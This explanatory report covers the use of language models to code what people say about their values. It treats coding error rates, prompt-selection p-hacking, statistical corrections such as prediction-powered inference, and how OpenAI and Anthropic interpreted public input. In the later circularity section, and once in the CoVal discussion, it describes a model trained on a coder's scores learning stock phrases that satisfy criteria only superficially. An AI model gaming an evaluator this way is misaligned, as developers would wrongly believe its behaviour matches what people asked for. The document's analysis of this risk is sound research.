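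For each hypothesis, Baumann and colleagues ran the same regression on the human labels and on each model's labels. They counted a model's conclusion as wrong if its labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, showed none where the human labels did, or showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50% of the time, barely better than the 53% that random labels would have produced. Each figure is the average of two error rates. With GPT-4o, 26% of the comparisons that showed no significant difference in the human labels showed one in the model's labels, and 36% of those that did show a significant difference in the human labels lost it or reversed it.

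Even when a model's coding led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% to 77% on average. Better coding lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. On one task, some model and prompt combinations had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

Part of the 31% reflects how fragile significance tests are. A p-value of 0.04 from human labels and 0.06 from a model's labels count as opposite conclusions, although the evidence is almost the same. The risk was highest, at nearly 70%, when p-values were close to 0.05. The models tested are now old, so the best current ones may do better.

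Baumann and colleagues found no significant correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. Passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee correct conclusions either. But they had removed the texts on which human coders disagreed, so agreement (alpha) was 1 for many tasks, and other tasks had only one label per text. With so little variation in alpha, a correlation would be hard to detect. The result is therefore weak evidence that human agreement makes no difference, though it is still a good reason not to assume that a model is safe to use wherever people agree.

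### Choosing a prompt that gives the desired result

A researcher who hopes to show that religious people care more about respect could code the explanations with several models and prompts, compare the groups each time, and report only the version that showed the difference. The chosen prompt might look reasonable, and other researchers could rerun it and get the same result.

Baumann and colleagues measured how often a researcher could reach a wrong conclusion by choosing among models and prompts. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one in 94.4% of cases. Where a significant difference existed, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still have produced a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hidden a real one in 68.1%.

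These percentages are high partly because there were 90 attempts, five prompts for each of 18 models. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, but readers still need to know how many attempts a team made.

The same thing can happen without any intent to mislead. A team may keep revising its prompt while the results look odd and stop when they look plausible. To avoid this, the team should judge prompts by their agreement with human codes and compare the groups only after choosing a prompt.

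*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter safeguard. Researchers publish their prompt and analysis plan, then run the study on the first suitable model that a company releases afterwards, so they can't tune the prompt to that model.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two questions with known answers. They asked how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none, and how often food diaries showed people eating less on the second of two ordinary days, which should be about half the time. When a prompt gave a false result on one model, it didn't give one on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the food diaries.

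Some of the false results with the food diaries may have been due to chance. The threshold was 53% of 100 pairs of days, and a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 about 31% of the time. Chance results often fail to repeat, which would make the safeguard look more effective than it is. The safeguard also can't remove an error that the old and new models share.

### The basic correction

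Suppose a model has coded every text and people have coded some of them. For any text,

human code = model code + (human code − model code)

Averaging over all the texts shows that the prevalence people would have reported equals the model's prevalence plus the average difference between human and model codes. Researchers know the model's prevalence for the full collection. They don't know the average difference, but they can estimate it from a random sample that people have coded. This gives

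corrected prevalence = model's prevalence in all texts + average (human code − model code) in the sample

Suppose a model assigns the code "truthfulness" to 30% of 10,000 rationales, and people code a random 500 of them without seeing the model's codes. If the model wrongly assigned the code to 45 of those 500 and missed it in 5, it overestimated the prevalence by (45 − 5)/500, or 8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 22%.

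The estimate has two sources of uncertainty, which are the choice of the 500 texts and the choice of the 10,000. For a 95% interval, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use

corrected prevalence ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 500 + variance of the model's codes / 10,000)

The differences are −1 for 45 texts, 1 for 5 and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 50/500 − 0.08², or 0.0936. The variance of the model's codes is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The margin is therefore 2.8 points. If people assigned the code to 110 of the 500 texts, which is also 22%, the possible estimates are:

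| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's codes only | 30% | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 500 human codes only | 22% | 18.4% to 25.6% |
| Basic correction | 22% | 19.2% to 24.8% |
| Tuned correction | 22% | 19.6% to 24.4% |

The model's own interval is the narrowest, but it excludes 22% because it doesn't account for coding errors. The basic correction is about as precise as 820 human codes would be without a model.

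### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same idea to medians, regressions and other statistics in a method they call prediction-powered inference. They acknowledge that survey statisticians already used the formula for averages, under the name "difference estimator". The method makes no assumption about the model's accuracy, but it does require that the human-coded texts represent the full collection and were not used to train or tune the model.

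With a poor model, the basic correction can give a worse estimate than using the human codes alone. This happens easily when a code is rare. Suppose people assign a code to 2% of texts, and a model finds all of these but also wrongly flags 3% of all texts. The model is 97% accurate, but its errors have a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.020 for the human codes, so the corrected interval is wider than the one from the human codes alone.

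*PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting the weight given to the model's codes. If they predict the human codes poorly, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human codes. In the example with 10,000 rationales, the best weight is about 0.65, which gives the tuned interval in the table.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how many human codes a study needs when it also uses a model. The number falls by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in human codes that the model's codes explain. In the example, R² is about 0.58, so about 210 human codes with a tuned correction would give an estimate as precise as 500 without a model.

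Another textbook correction uses the model's overall error rates. It subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported prevalence, then divides the result by the share of true cases the model finds minus the false-alarm rate. This also gives 22% in the example. But it can make comparisons between groups less accurate, because it assumes that the error rates are the same in every group. It would increase the false 8-point difference between religious and secular participants to about 12 points. In Yue and Vance's data, a correction of this kind more than doubled Haiku's false trend, from 0.93 to 2.02 points per level. Researchers can avoid this by applying the basic correction separately within each group.

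### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to relate codes to several characteristics of the participants. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning for this purpose. It replaces each text's code with a corrected value:

corrected value = predicted code + (human code − predicted code) / probability of selection

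The second part applies only to texts that people coded. In the example, each text had a 5% chance of selection, so dividing by 0.05 multiplies the difference by 20. If the model's code is the prediction, a text that the model coded 1 and a person coded 0 gets the value 1 − 20, or −19. This value can't be interpreted for a single text, but the values for all 10,000 texts add up to 3,000 + 20 × (5 − 45), or 2,200, which is again 22%. The researchers can then use the corrected values as the outcome in a regression.

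In the full method, a small statistical model predicts the human code from the language model's code and other information about the text. The researchers train the statistical model on one part of the human-coded sample and apply it to another, so it never predicts the code for a text it was trained on. The result stays valid even if the predictions are poor.

The method also lets researchers sample some texts at a higher rate than others. For example, they could select 20% of the rationales from a small religious group and 4% of the rest. They only need to know each text's probability of selection, and none can be zero.

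Egami and colleagues tested the method with 100 human codes per dataset. On a misinformation task, the model was 78% accurate, but its uncorrected prevalence estimate was off by 9 points, and its 95% intervals contained the right answer less than 1% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it 96% of the time, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human codes alone. On a toxicity task where the model was only 57% accurate, the typical error was 4.9 points after correction and 5.0 for the human codes alone, so adding the model's codes did no harm but barely improved the estimate.

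### How well the corrections work in practice

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference on four datasets. It measured how close each method came to the results that expert codes for every text would give. On average, both came closer than using only the available expert codes. Design-based supervised learning usually did better than prediction-powered inference, but on one dataset it did worse than using only the expert codes. Both methods were unstable with fewer than 200 expert codes.

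Baumann and colleagues were less positive about the corrections, which in their tests greatly reduced false differences but missed many real ones. The rate of missed or reversed differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than when researchers mixed human and model codes without correcting them. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the uncorrected mixture also produced false differences 30% to 38% of the time. A more serious problem is that 1,000 human codes alone led to fewer wrong conclusions, on average, than any method that used a model.

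Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far the estimates were from the right values, while Baumann and colleagues counted verdicts about statistical significance. The two studies also used different tasks, and a correction can add little to the human codes on tasks where the model predicts them poorly. Teams should therefore report the estimate from the human codes alone next to the corrected one. They should decide in advance which is the main result, so that they can't choose the one they prefer after seeing both.

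Coding errors are harder to correct for small groups. In Yue and Vance's simulations, 95% intervals from *PPI++* contained the right value as little as 55% of the time for some statistics, because a small random sample often missed the few comments that mattered most. Their method selects more of those comments for human coding and corrects for the unequal selection. With 1,000 human labels, it could rule out Haiku's false trend.

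### When the human code may be wrong

All these corrections treat the human codes as correct. In the example, 22% estimates what the human coders would have reported for all 10,000 rationales. If an expert agreed with the model on 20 of its 45 supposed false positives, the prevalence in the sample would be 26%, outside the corrected interval. Liu and Tian's blind test suggests that this could happen when human coders share an overly cautious reading.

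*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds expert review. Two people code the random sample, and an expert decides the final code for a random part of it. Researchers use the expert's decisions to correct the human codes, then use the corrected human codes to correct the model's. The expert can review more of the texts the coders disagreed on, but must also review some they agreed on, since both coders may have made the same mistake.

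In tests on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's decisions. The target is then the code the expert would assign, which Chew and Williams distinguish from objective truth.

Some texts, such as the remark that an answer was "fairer", have no single right code even for an expert. Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds for these. Researchers identify the ambiguous texts and calculate the code's prevalence twice, first as if none of them had the code and then as if all of them did. If 18% of rationales clearly ask for respect and another 10% are ambiguous, the prevalence is between 18% and 28%.

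Nakamura and colleagues recommend treating a text as ambiguous whenever another code is defensible. Marking too many texts as ambiguous only widens the range, but marking too few can make it misleadingly narrow.

People can't check every text for ambiguity, so the method uses disagreement between models as a rough guide and corrects the resulting estimate with a random sample. Suppose models disagree on 12% of all texts. People review a random sample of 500 and find that 18 texts are clear even though the models disagreed on them, and 8 are ambiguous even though the models agreed. The correction is (8 − 18)/500, or −2 percentage points, so about 10% of all texts are ambiguous.

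The basic version assumes that the codes on clear texts are correct, so a model that over-assigns a code to clear texts would still shift the whole range. The bounds also leave out sampling uncertainty, and they may be too wide to be useful. Nakamura and colleagues' three human coders disagreed on 28% of texts, and if all of those were treated as ambiguous, the range would be 28 points wide.

The range of possible values is even wider for a difference between groups. If between 30% and 40% of one group mention a value, and between 15% and 25% of another group do, the difference could be from 5 to 25 percentage points. We could still tell which group mentions the value more often.

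### Designing and reporting a study

A team should use separate texts for tuning and testing. For tuning, Nakamura and colleagues advise coding a small random sample by hand and revising the codebook where it proves unclear. Several models then code more texts, and people review those on which the models disagree. The team drops any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another. After that, it makes no further changes to the codebook, model or prompt.

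To test the model, people code a new random sample from the full collection without seeing the model's codes. Reusing the tuning texts would make the correction too small, because the team has already adjusted the prompt to avoid errors on them. The difficult texts that people reviewed during tuning are also unsuitable, because the model probably makes more errors on them than on the rest.

The team should choose the size of the test sample in advance. If it keeps adding human codes and stops once the interval is narrow enough, an ordinary 95% interval may no longer be valid. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals for this case.

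Each group that the study compares needs enough texts in the test sample. With the error rates in the example, 50 human-coded texts from a group would leave a margin of error of about 8.5 points on that group's corrected prevalence. With 250 texts in each of two groups, a test for whether the model's bias differs between them could easily miss a 5-point gap, so it is safer to correct each group's result whether or not the test finds one.

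The team should use the same model throughout the study, so it needs to record the exact version or choose a model whose weights it can store. Even then, some labels can change. When Yue and Vance had Haiku relabel about 60,000 comments in a later batch, 2.4% of the labels changed. If a company withdraws the model midway, the team needs to recode the texts with another model and calculate a new correction. It can reuse the same test codes, provided nobody uses them to tune the new prompt.

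Drawing on the recommendations of Baumann, Thomas, Nakamura and their colleagues, a report should include:

- the codebook, the full prompt, the model version and its settings
- every model and prompt the team tried, and how it chose between them
- the number of unusable answers and how the team handled them
- agreement between people, and between people and the model, with the prevalence of each code
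- the model's false positives and false negatives in the test sample, for each code and each group
- the main results from the model alone, from the human codes alone and after correction
- the human and model codes themselves, where participants' privacy allows it

Yang and Wang also recommend repeating the main analysis with several strong models. If the direction of a result differs between models even after correction, the team should report the result as inconclusive.

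## How have AI developers used models to interpret what people value?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked large numbers of people what they want from AI and used their own models to interpret the answers. Because these companies also decide how ChatGPT and Claude behave, a misinterpretation could affect the products as well as the published results. Both companies report checking this work, but most of the checks don't compare a model's interpretation of a statement with a person's independent interpretation.

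### From written justifications to OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to compare the Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries and to propose changes where they disagreed with it.

Participants, who did not read the Spec, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts to which people might reasonably want different answers, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and wrote an explanation of their choices, in their native language if they wished.

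To find disagreements between participants and the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

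OpenAI concluded that people largely agree with the Spec. But the 80% also depends on whether the ranker applies the Spec as OpenAI intends. For example, the Spec's statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum could support several different rankings. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the Spec. If the ranker favours responses that people generally like, its rankings will match participants' even where the Spec gives little guidance, and the 80% will overstate support for the Spec.

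OpenAI could separate the two by having the people who wrote the Spec rank a sample of responses and comparing their rankings with the ranker's. It reports no such test and says that measuring the accuracy of such a ranker remains an open problem.

OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated one, a reasoning model examined the rankings and justifications, proposed changes, and used the ranker to select those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. One version read large batches of conversations and another read one conversation at a time, and their proposals overlapped substantially.

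This procedure can select a rule that participants never wanted. Suppose they preferred a response because it was short, and it was also the most neutral of the four. A new rule requiring neutrality would make the ranker agree with them more often. Their written justifications could reveal the mistake, but the selection step compares only rankings.

In the human-first route, a researcher read the data and proposed changes. A reasoning model then classified participants' justifications as supporting, refuting or not addressing the intent behind each change. This is similar to coding a value as wanted, unwanted or absent. If someone wrote "it gave both sides", one coder might count this as support for a general rule about political neutrality, while a stricter coder would treat it as a comment on a single answer. OpenAI reports no human check of the model's classifications, but acknowledges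 that deciding whether remarks about one conversation support a general rule is "not an exact science".

The human-first route caught at least one point that the automated route missed. In one conversation, the people using it inferred that participants would want the model to pay attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI gives no other examples, so we can't tell how often this happened, but other studies also found that models have trouble with needs and values that people express indirectly. Such omissions are hard to notice because reviewers never see a proposal that the model failed to make.

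OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. They weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, practical constraints and risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. The research team revised the proposals during this review.

OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals expressed what they meant. This is the most important missing check, because someone can prefer one response without wanting the rule that a researcher or model infers from it. Asking them would have been practical, since 685 of the participants returned for a later study. OpenAI could have shown them each proposed rule with several responses that follow it, including some they might dislike.

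### Reducing participants' criteria to four per prompt

Participants in the same study also described what a good response should do or avoid. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria into a public dataset. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10, with negative numbers for things to avoid. They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants did not see.

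Language-model classifiers then removed criteria that ignored the instructions (such as "I like this"), were unclear, contradicted themselves or had little to do with the prompt. About 15,000 criteria remained, covering 986 prompts. Hitzig and colleagues don't report how many criteria the classifiers removed or how often a person would have agreed with them.

Some of these decisions require interpretation. One example of a contradictory criterion is "be neutral and take a position on one side". The writer may have been confused, or may have wanted the response to present both sides fairly before reaching a conclusion. The classifiers kept a similar criterion for the prompt about basic income, which was to be neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming. If the classifiers tend to reject criteria from people who write less fluently, those people's views will be underrepresented. However, the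 classifiers kept many ungrammatical criteria, so they weren't simply removing poor writing.

The full version of the dataset has about 15 criteria per prompt. For the core version, Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human review to rewrite the criteria as things a response should do, merge duplicates, and keep up to four highly rated criteria that didn't conflict. About 95% of prompts ended up with four. The published examples show that this process can change or remove what people asked for:

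| Prompt | Criterion in the full version | Closest criterion in the core version |
|---|---|---|
| How to avoid hiring women without getting sued | Avoid endorsing or repeating sexist stereotypes | Challenge sexist stereotypes |
| How to avoid hiring women without getting sued | State a clear moral objection to the discrimination | None |
| Economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal | Assess how it affects gender equality, with benefits and harms | Mention how it affects gender equality |
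| Economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal | Include relevant Islamic context | None |

A response can avoid repeating a stereotype without mentioning it, but has to mention the stereotype to challenge it. The stronger wording may come from merging in another criterion, which asked for examples of successful women to counter outdated ideas. The missing criteria are expected, since only four were kept. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and they released the full version so that others can see what the core version leaves out.

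Some conflicts remain even in the core version. In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One core criterion requires the model to avoid expressing personal opinions, and another requires it to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would consider that affirmation an opinion.

The scoring of this example also looks wrong. The chat version of GPT-5 received credit for affirming that same-sex relationships are equally legitimate, but its published reply never does so. It leaves a blank for the family's own belief and encourages kindness towards everyone. This is one case among many, but a blind human check could measure how often the scoring credits replies with values they don't express.

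### Testing criteria by predicting rankings

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria by turning them into scores and checking whether people preferred the responses with higher scores. In the core version, a response's score is the share of criteria it satisfies. In the full version, each satisfied criterion adds

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

and the total is then divided by the highest achievable total. If 16 people gave a criterion an average rating of 6, it adds 6 × 2 = 12. A criterion that only its author rated, at 9, adds 9. One person's strongly held wish can therefore count for three-quarters as much as a more moderate wish shared by 16 people.

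The test used 140 prompts and 982 participants, 297 of whom had not taken part in the original study. Participants ranked three responses to each prompt: the favourite from the original study, a rewrite designed to satisfy more of the criteria, and a rewrite for general helpfulness and clarity.

When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Hitzig and colleagues also averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt. The scores matched the average ranking for 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the core version.

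The score matches the crowd more closely than it matches individuals because averaging removes individual differences. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer the more popular response. A score that identifies the more popular response in 75% of pairs will match individual choices 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of the time. Even a score that always identified the more popular response would match only 70% of individual choices.

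The 75% figure may overstate how good the criteria are, because one of the three responses was written to satisfy them. On the responses from the original study, the match with the crowd was only 61% for the full version and 58% for the core version. Hitzig and colleagues warn that these figures are hard to compare with the later ones. But the original responses had a wider range of scores, which should have made them easier to put in order. The later match may have been higher because the rewriting made the test easier, or because people disagreed more about the original responses, which were meant to represent different points of view.

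The CoVal test checks how well a score predicts people's rankings, whereas intercoder agreement compares two readings of the same text. The score depends on cleaning the criteria, rewriting them, judging whether each response satisfies them, and adding up the results. It can predict rankings well even if one of these steps went wrong.

For example, a model might misread a request for a non-judgemental response as a request to present both sides. The score would still predict the participant's ranking if responses that present both sides also tended to be less judgemental. A model could also interpret every criterion correctly and still predict rankings poorly, because people wanted different things or because their stated reasons didn't drive their choices.

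The test also shows little about what the core version lost. The core version has about a quarter as many criteria as the full version, yet the two put responses in the same order about 90% of the time and matched the crowd equally well. That is a good result for predicting which response most people will like, but for studying what people value, it means that a minority's request, such as the one for Islamic context, could disappear with almost no effect on the test results.

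Still, the test has an advantage over intercoder agreement because it compares the scores with people's own choices instead of another reader's interpretation. Its results are good evidence that the criteria contain information about preferences. To check the interpretation as well, researchers could show participants the core criteria next to the ones they wrote and ask whether any core criterion expresses what they meant.

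Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare five models from the GPT-5 family, but they don't report changing a model because of the results. They recommend CoVal mainly for diagnosis and research. One of their concerns is that a model trained to get high scores could learn to satisfy the criteria only superficially.

### Claude as interviewer and coder

In Anthropic's interview study, Claude both asked the questions and coded the answers. Anthropic (2025) first tested this approach on 1,250 professionals in 10- to 15-minute interviews. Human researchers reviewed the interview plan, and one worked with the AI interviewer to analyse the transcripts. A separate AI tool identified themes and estimated how common they were. Anthropic published the transcripts, so other researchers can code them independently.

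The main study of 80,508 Claude users followed in December 2025. Claude asked everyone a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. These follow-ups can influence what people say before coding begins. The blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508* reproduces part of one participant's interview. The participant complained that small tasks made it hard to reach "the meat of an issue". Claude described this as friction with "the deeper work you want to do" and asked what handing over the small tasks would free the participant to do. Claude's interpretation is reasonable, but if a participant simply agrees with such a summary, the resulting code may reflect Claude's wording more than the participant's.

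When Claude assigned people a single main hope, the most common was "professional excellence", at 18.8%, while "time freedom" accounted for 11.1%. But Anthropic found that many people first talked about productivity, then described something else when asked why it mattered. For example, a worker in Colombia said that AI made them more efficient at work and had let them cook with their mother. A coder would choose professional excellence if they went by the first thing this person mentioned, but time freedom if they looked for the underlying goal. The gap between the two percentages therefore depends partly on how Claude handled such answers.

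People had 2.3 coded concerns on average, and the most common was unreliability, at 26.7%. Anthropic also used classifiers to look for benefits and harms anywhere in the interview, and these found that 37% of people raised unreliability. The second figure covers more text and focuses on how unreliability affects decisions, so the two don't contradict each other. The apparent prevalence of a concern depends on how it is defined and how much text the coder reads.

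Anthropic's article gives no figure for agreement between Claude and human coders, and the details of its methods and limitations are in a separate appendix. Researchers manually reviewed the quotes selected for publication, but they did so to remove identifying details. Claude had also helped select those quotes as representative, so they illustrate the categories but can't be used to estimate how often Claude chose the wrong category.

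Anthropic compared Claude's coding with that of human raters in a separate 2025 study of emotional conversations. According to the study's appendix, the raters and Claude agreed on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time and on whether Claude pushed back 89.8% of the time. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement and cover different categories, so they can't establish the accuracy of the codes for hopes and concerns.

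A second analysis, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), went further beyond what people had said directly. It used Claude to infer their occupations and career stages, how much AI had raised their productivity, and whether they felt it threatened their jobs. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of an occupation's tasks that Claude does, the share of people who felt threatened rose by 1.3 points.

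Anthropic warns that these inferences could be wrong because the interviews didn't ask directly about many of the variables, and recommends confirming the results with structured surveys. What people choose to mention could also bias the results. Someone worried about losing their job has more reason to mention their occupation, so the people whose occupations Claude could infer may have been more worried than the rest. A survey that asked everyone about their occupation would fix this, but better coding would not.

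Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude. Most of the consequences it names are further research, including a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time. It also tells participants in the December interviews that it will use their responses to improve its models and services. But it doesn't link any particular finding to a change in Claude's behaviour, so outsiders can't trace how a coding error might have affected the model.

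### The human check in *Values in the Wild*

Anthropic reported a more detailed human check in an earlier project, but that project mainly coded the values Claude expressed. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values in 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025. The model wrote its own short labels instead of choosing from a codebook, and identified 3,307 AI values and 2,483 human ones.

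Claude found AI values in 98.6% of the conversations but human values in only 45.1%. A major reason is that Claude could infer AI values from the way an assistant responded but, to protect privacy, was supposed to record human values only when users stated them explicitly. For example, if a user said they wanted a family reunion to strengthen family bonds, Claude would record "family bonds". It would not infer that the user cared about relatives with less money because they were considering a cheap campground.

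Using a separate prompt, Claude classified how the assistant responded to the user's values, including values that the user "strongly implies", and found human values in 64.3% of the same conversations. The rule about implied values probably accounts for much of the 19-point difference.

The labels can also be misleading without their context. The most common human value was "authenticity", found in 3.8% of conversations. But it appeared most often when people wanted help with marketing, fiction or job applications and other career materials. Many of them may have wanted their writing to sound genuine, which doesn't necessarily mean that authenticity is one of their guiding principles.

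Six people checked Claude's output on 80 conversations. They were told to think of the values they would have identified, then judge whether Claude's labels covered these and whether its reasoning inferred too much or too little. They found the output matched human judgement in 98.8% of cases for AI values (equivalent to 79 of the 80 conversations) and 93.8% for human values (75 of 80).

These percentages measure how often reviewers accepted Claude's answer after seeing its labels and reasoning. Seeing them probably raised agreement, as it did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not measure whether the reviewers agreed with one another. The 80 conversations were ones that users had submitted as feedback, so they may not represent the full collection.

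Reviewers found that when Claude wrote a prayer at a user's request, the model coder could record "religious devotion" as one of Claude's values. Huang and colleagues note that writing a prayer doesn't mean endorsing its message. A model could make the same mistake when coding people's values, by treating a speech someone had pasted in for editing as that person's own opinion. The prompt for human values therefore included an instruction not to count text that users had not written themselves.

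Huang and colleagues also used rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" to find possible attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards, which they passed to Anthropic's safety teams for investigation. Coding errors do less harm in this kind of search because the safety teams can dismiss false alarms.

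## Is it circular to interpret alignment data with the models it is meant to align?

Anthropic had Claude interview people about AI and code their answers, and it says the results inform how it builds Claude. This looks circular, because a model with mistaken assumptions about people would help decide what later models learn about people. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model coder interprets people's statements using what it learned in training, including assumptions about which values are common and how people express them.
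2. Its codes influence what developers want later models to do.
3. Developers use similar model coders to check whether the later models do it.
4. If the coder misread people at the start, a similar coder will probably misread the new models' answers in the same way, so the mistake may never come to light.

There is good evidence that a language model's training can affect how it codes text. GPT-3.5, for example, made parents in Cox's Bazar seem far more secular than sociologists found them. It is harder to trace how such codes affect later models, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has shown how a particular code changed a model's behaviour. But similar models are used in evaluation, and OpenAI acknowledges that its Model Spec Ranker learned partly from human preference data.

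Using a model to interpret the data meant to align it isn't circular in the strict sense of assuming its conclusion, because people's statements come from outside the model. But those statements can correct the model's assumptions only if the process includes a check that would reveal when the model has misread them.

### Where a misreading can enter

Suppose a participant who believes that younger people should defer to their elders writes, "It should have told me to ask my grandmother first," and a model interprets the remark as a wish for a second opinion. This mistake could be introduced at several stages, or pass through them uncorrected.

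| Stage | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Interviewing | The AI asks, "So you wanted a second opinion?" and the participant says yes |
| Creating categories | The codebook has a code for seeking advice but none for respecting elders |
| Coding | The codebook has both codes, but the model picks the one for seeking advice |
| Summarising | The model codes the remark correctly but leaves respect for elders out of its summary |
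| Training | A new model learns to recommend second opinions, mostly from professionals |
| Evaluation | A similar coder gives the new model credit for doing what people asked |

Coding mistakes are the easiest to repair because researchers who keep the original texts can code them again. A leading interview question does more lasting damage because nobody can recover what the participant would have said without it. A missing category is easy to overlook because the usual tests measure agreement only on the codes that exist. For example, a model and three human coders could agree perfectly on which participants want advice, while none of them records respect for elders because it has no code.

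### When errors cancel out

The argument assumes that making the same mistake twice is harmful. A numerical example shows that it can be harmless.

Suppose 40% of people's explanations express a value. A language model that codes the explanations detects the value in 60% of those cases and wrongly finds it in 5% of the others, so it marks 27% of all explanations as expressing the value (0.60 × 40% + 0.05 × 60%). A developer wants a new model to express the value as often as people do, and adjusts the new model until the coder also marks 27% of the new model's answers.

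If the coder has the same error rates on the model's answers, the model actually expresses the value in 40% of them. The coded rate of 27% is then too low for both people and the model, but it correctly shows that they express the value equally often. If the coder instead detects the value 90% of the time in fluent model text, a coded rate of 27% means that the model expresses it in only about 26% of its answers. The coded rates for people and the model still match, even though the model expresses the value much less often than people do.

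The textbook correction for a coder's error rates gives the true share in these and other cases:

| Cases the coder finds in model text | False alarms in model text | True share when the coder reports 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 40% |
| 90% | 5% | 26% |
| 90% | 15% | 16% |
| 45% | 5% | 55% |

The circularity therefore does harm when the coder makes different errors on human text than on model text, and the model being aligned may then express a value too often or too rarely.

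Even if the coder makes errors at the same rates on human and model text, the comparison is unreliable when the coder can barely detect the value. Suppose it detects only 10% of real cases in both kinds of text and has a 5% false alarm rate. If 40% of people expressed the value, it would report 7%. It would report 5% for a model that never expressed the value and 10% for one that always did. A developer who accepted any result within 2 points of the human figure would therefore accept models whose true share was anywhere from 0% to 80%. In the extreme case, where a value has no code, such as respect for elders in the example, the comparison provides no information about it.

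Training can also make the error rates diverge. If a developer rewards a model whenever the coder finds respect in its answers, the model may learn stock phrases such as "I completely respect your choice". The coder would detect respect more easily in these answers than in a person's complaint about being talked down to. It would also find respect in some answers that are condescending apart from the stock phrase. Both changes would make the new model look more respectful than it is.

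Correcting the figure for people but not the figure for the model can be worse than correcting neither. Suppose human coders find that the true figure for people is 40%, and the developer raises the target from 27% to 40% but keeps using the uncorrected coder on the model's answers. If that coder still detects the value in 60% of the answers that express it and wrongly codes it in 5% of those that don't, it will report 40% only when the model expresses the value in 64% of its answers. Developers should use human codes to correct both figures.

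### Values in human and model rationales

Researchers could test for unequal errors directly by having people and a model code the same mixture of human and model rationales. The closest evidence so far is from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which used a model-based classifier to compare the values in both kinds of text.

The dilemmas came from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements with explanations. Ten models judged rewritten versions of the same dilemmas and explained their verdicts. The classifier extracted 3,783 different value expressions from all the explanations. Software grouped similar expressions, GPT-4o-mini named the groups, and five people revised them into a list of 60 values.

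The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were on both lists. The largest difference was for autonomy, which accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

The classifier could have produced some of this gap by making more random errors on informal Reddit comments than on tidy model text. But if people's values were as concentrated as the models', the classifier would have had to pick one of the 60 values at random for about 71% of people's mentions to bring the top-ten share down to 35.2%. That seems unlikely, because researchers had validated the classifier extensively with human annotators.

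The study's design may also have contributed to the gap. People replied to the original posts, whereas the models saw more abstract retellings, which may have left out details that prompt people to mention less common values. Each model also answered the same prompt many times, while the comments came from a large online community. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

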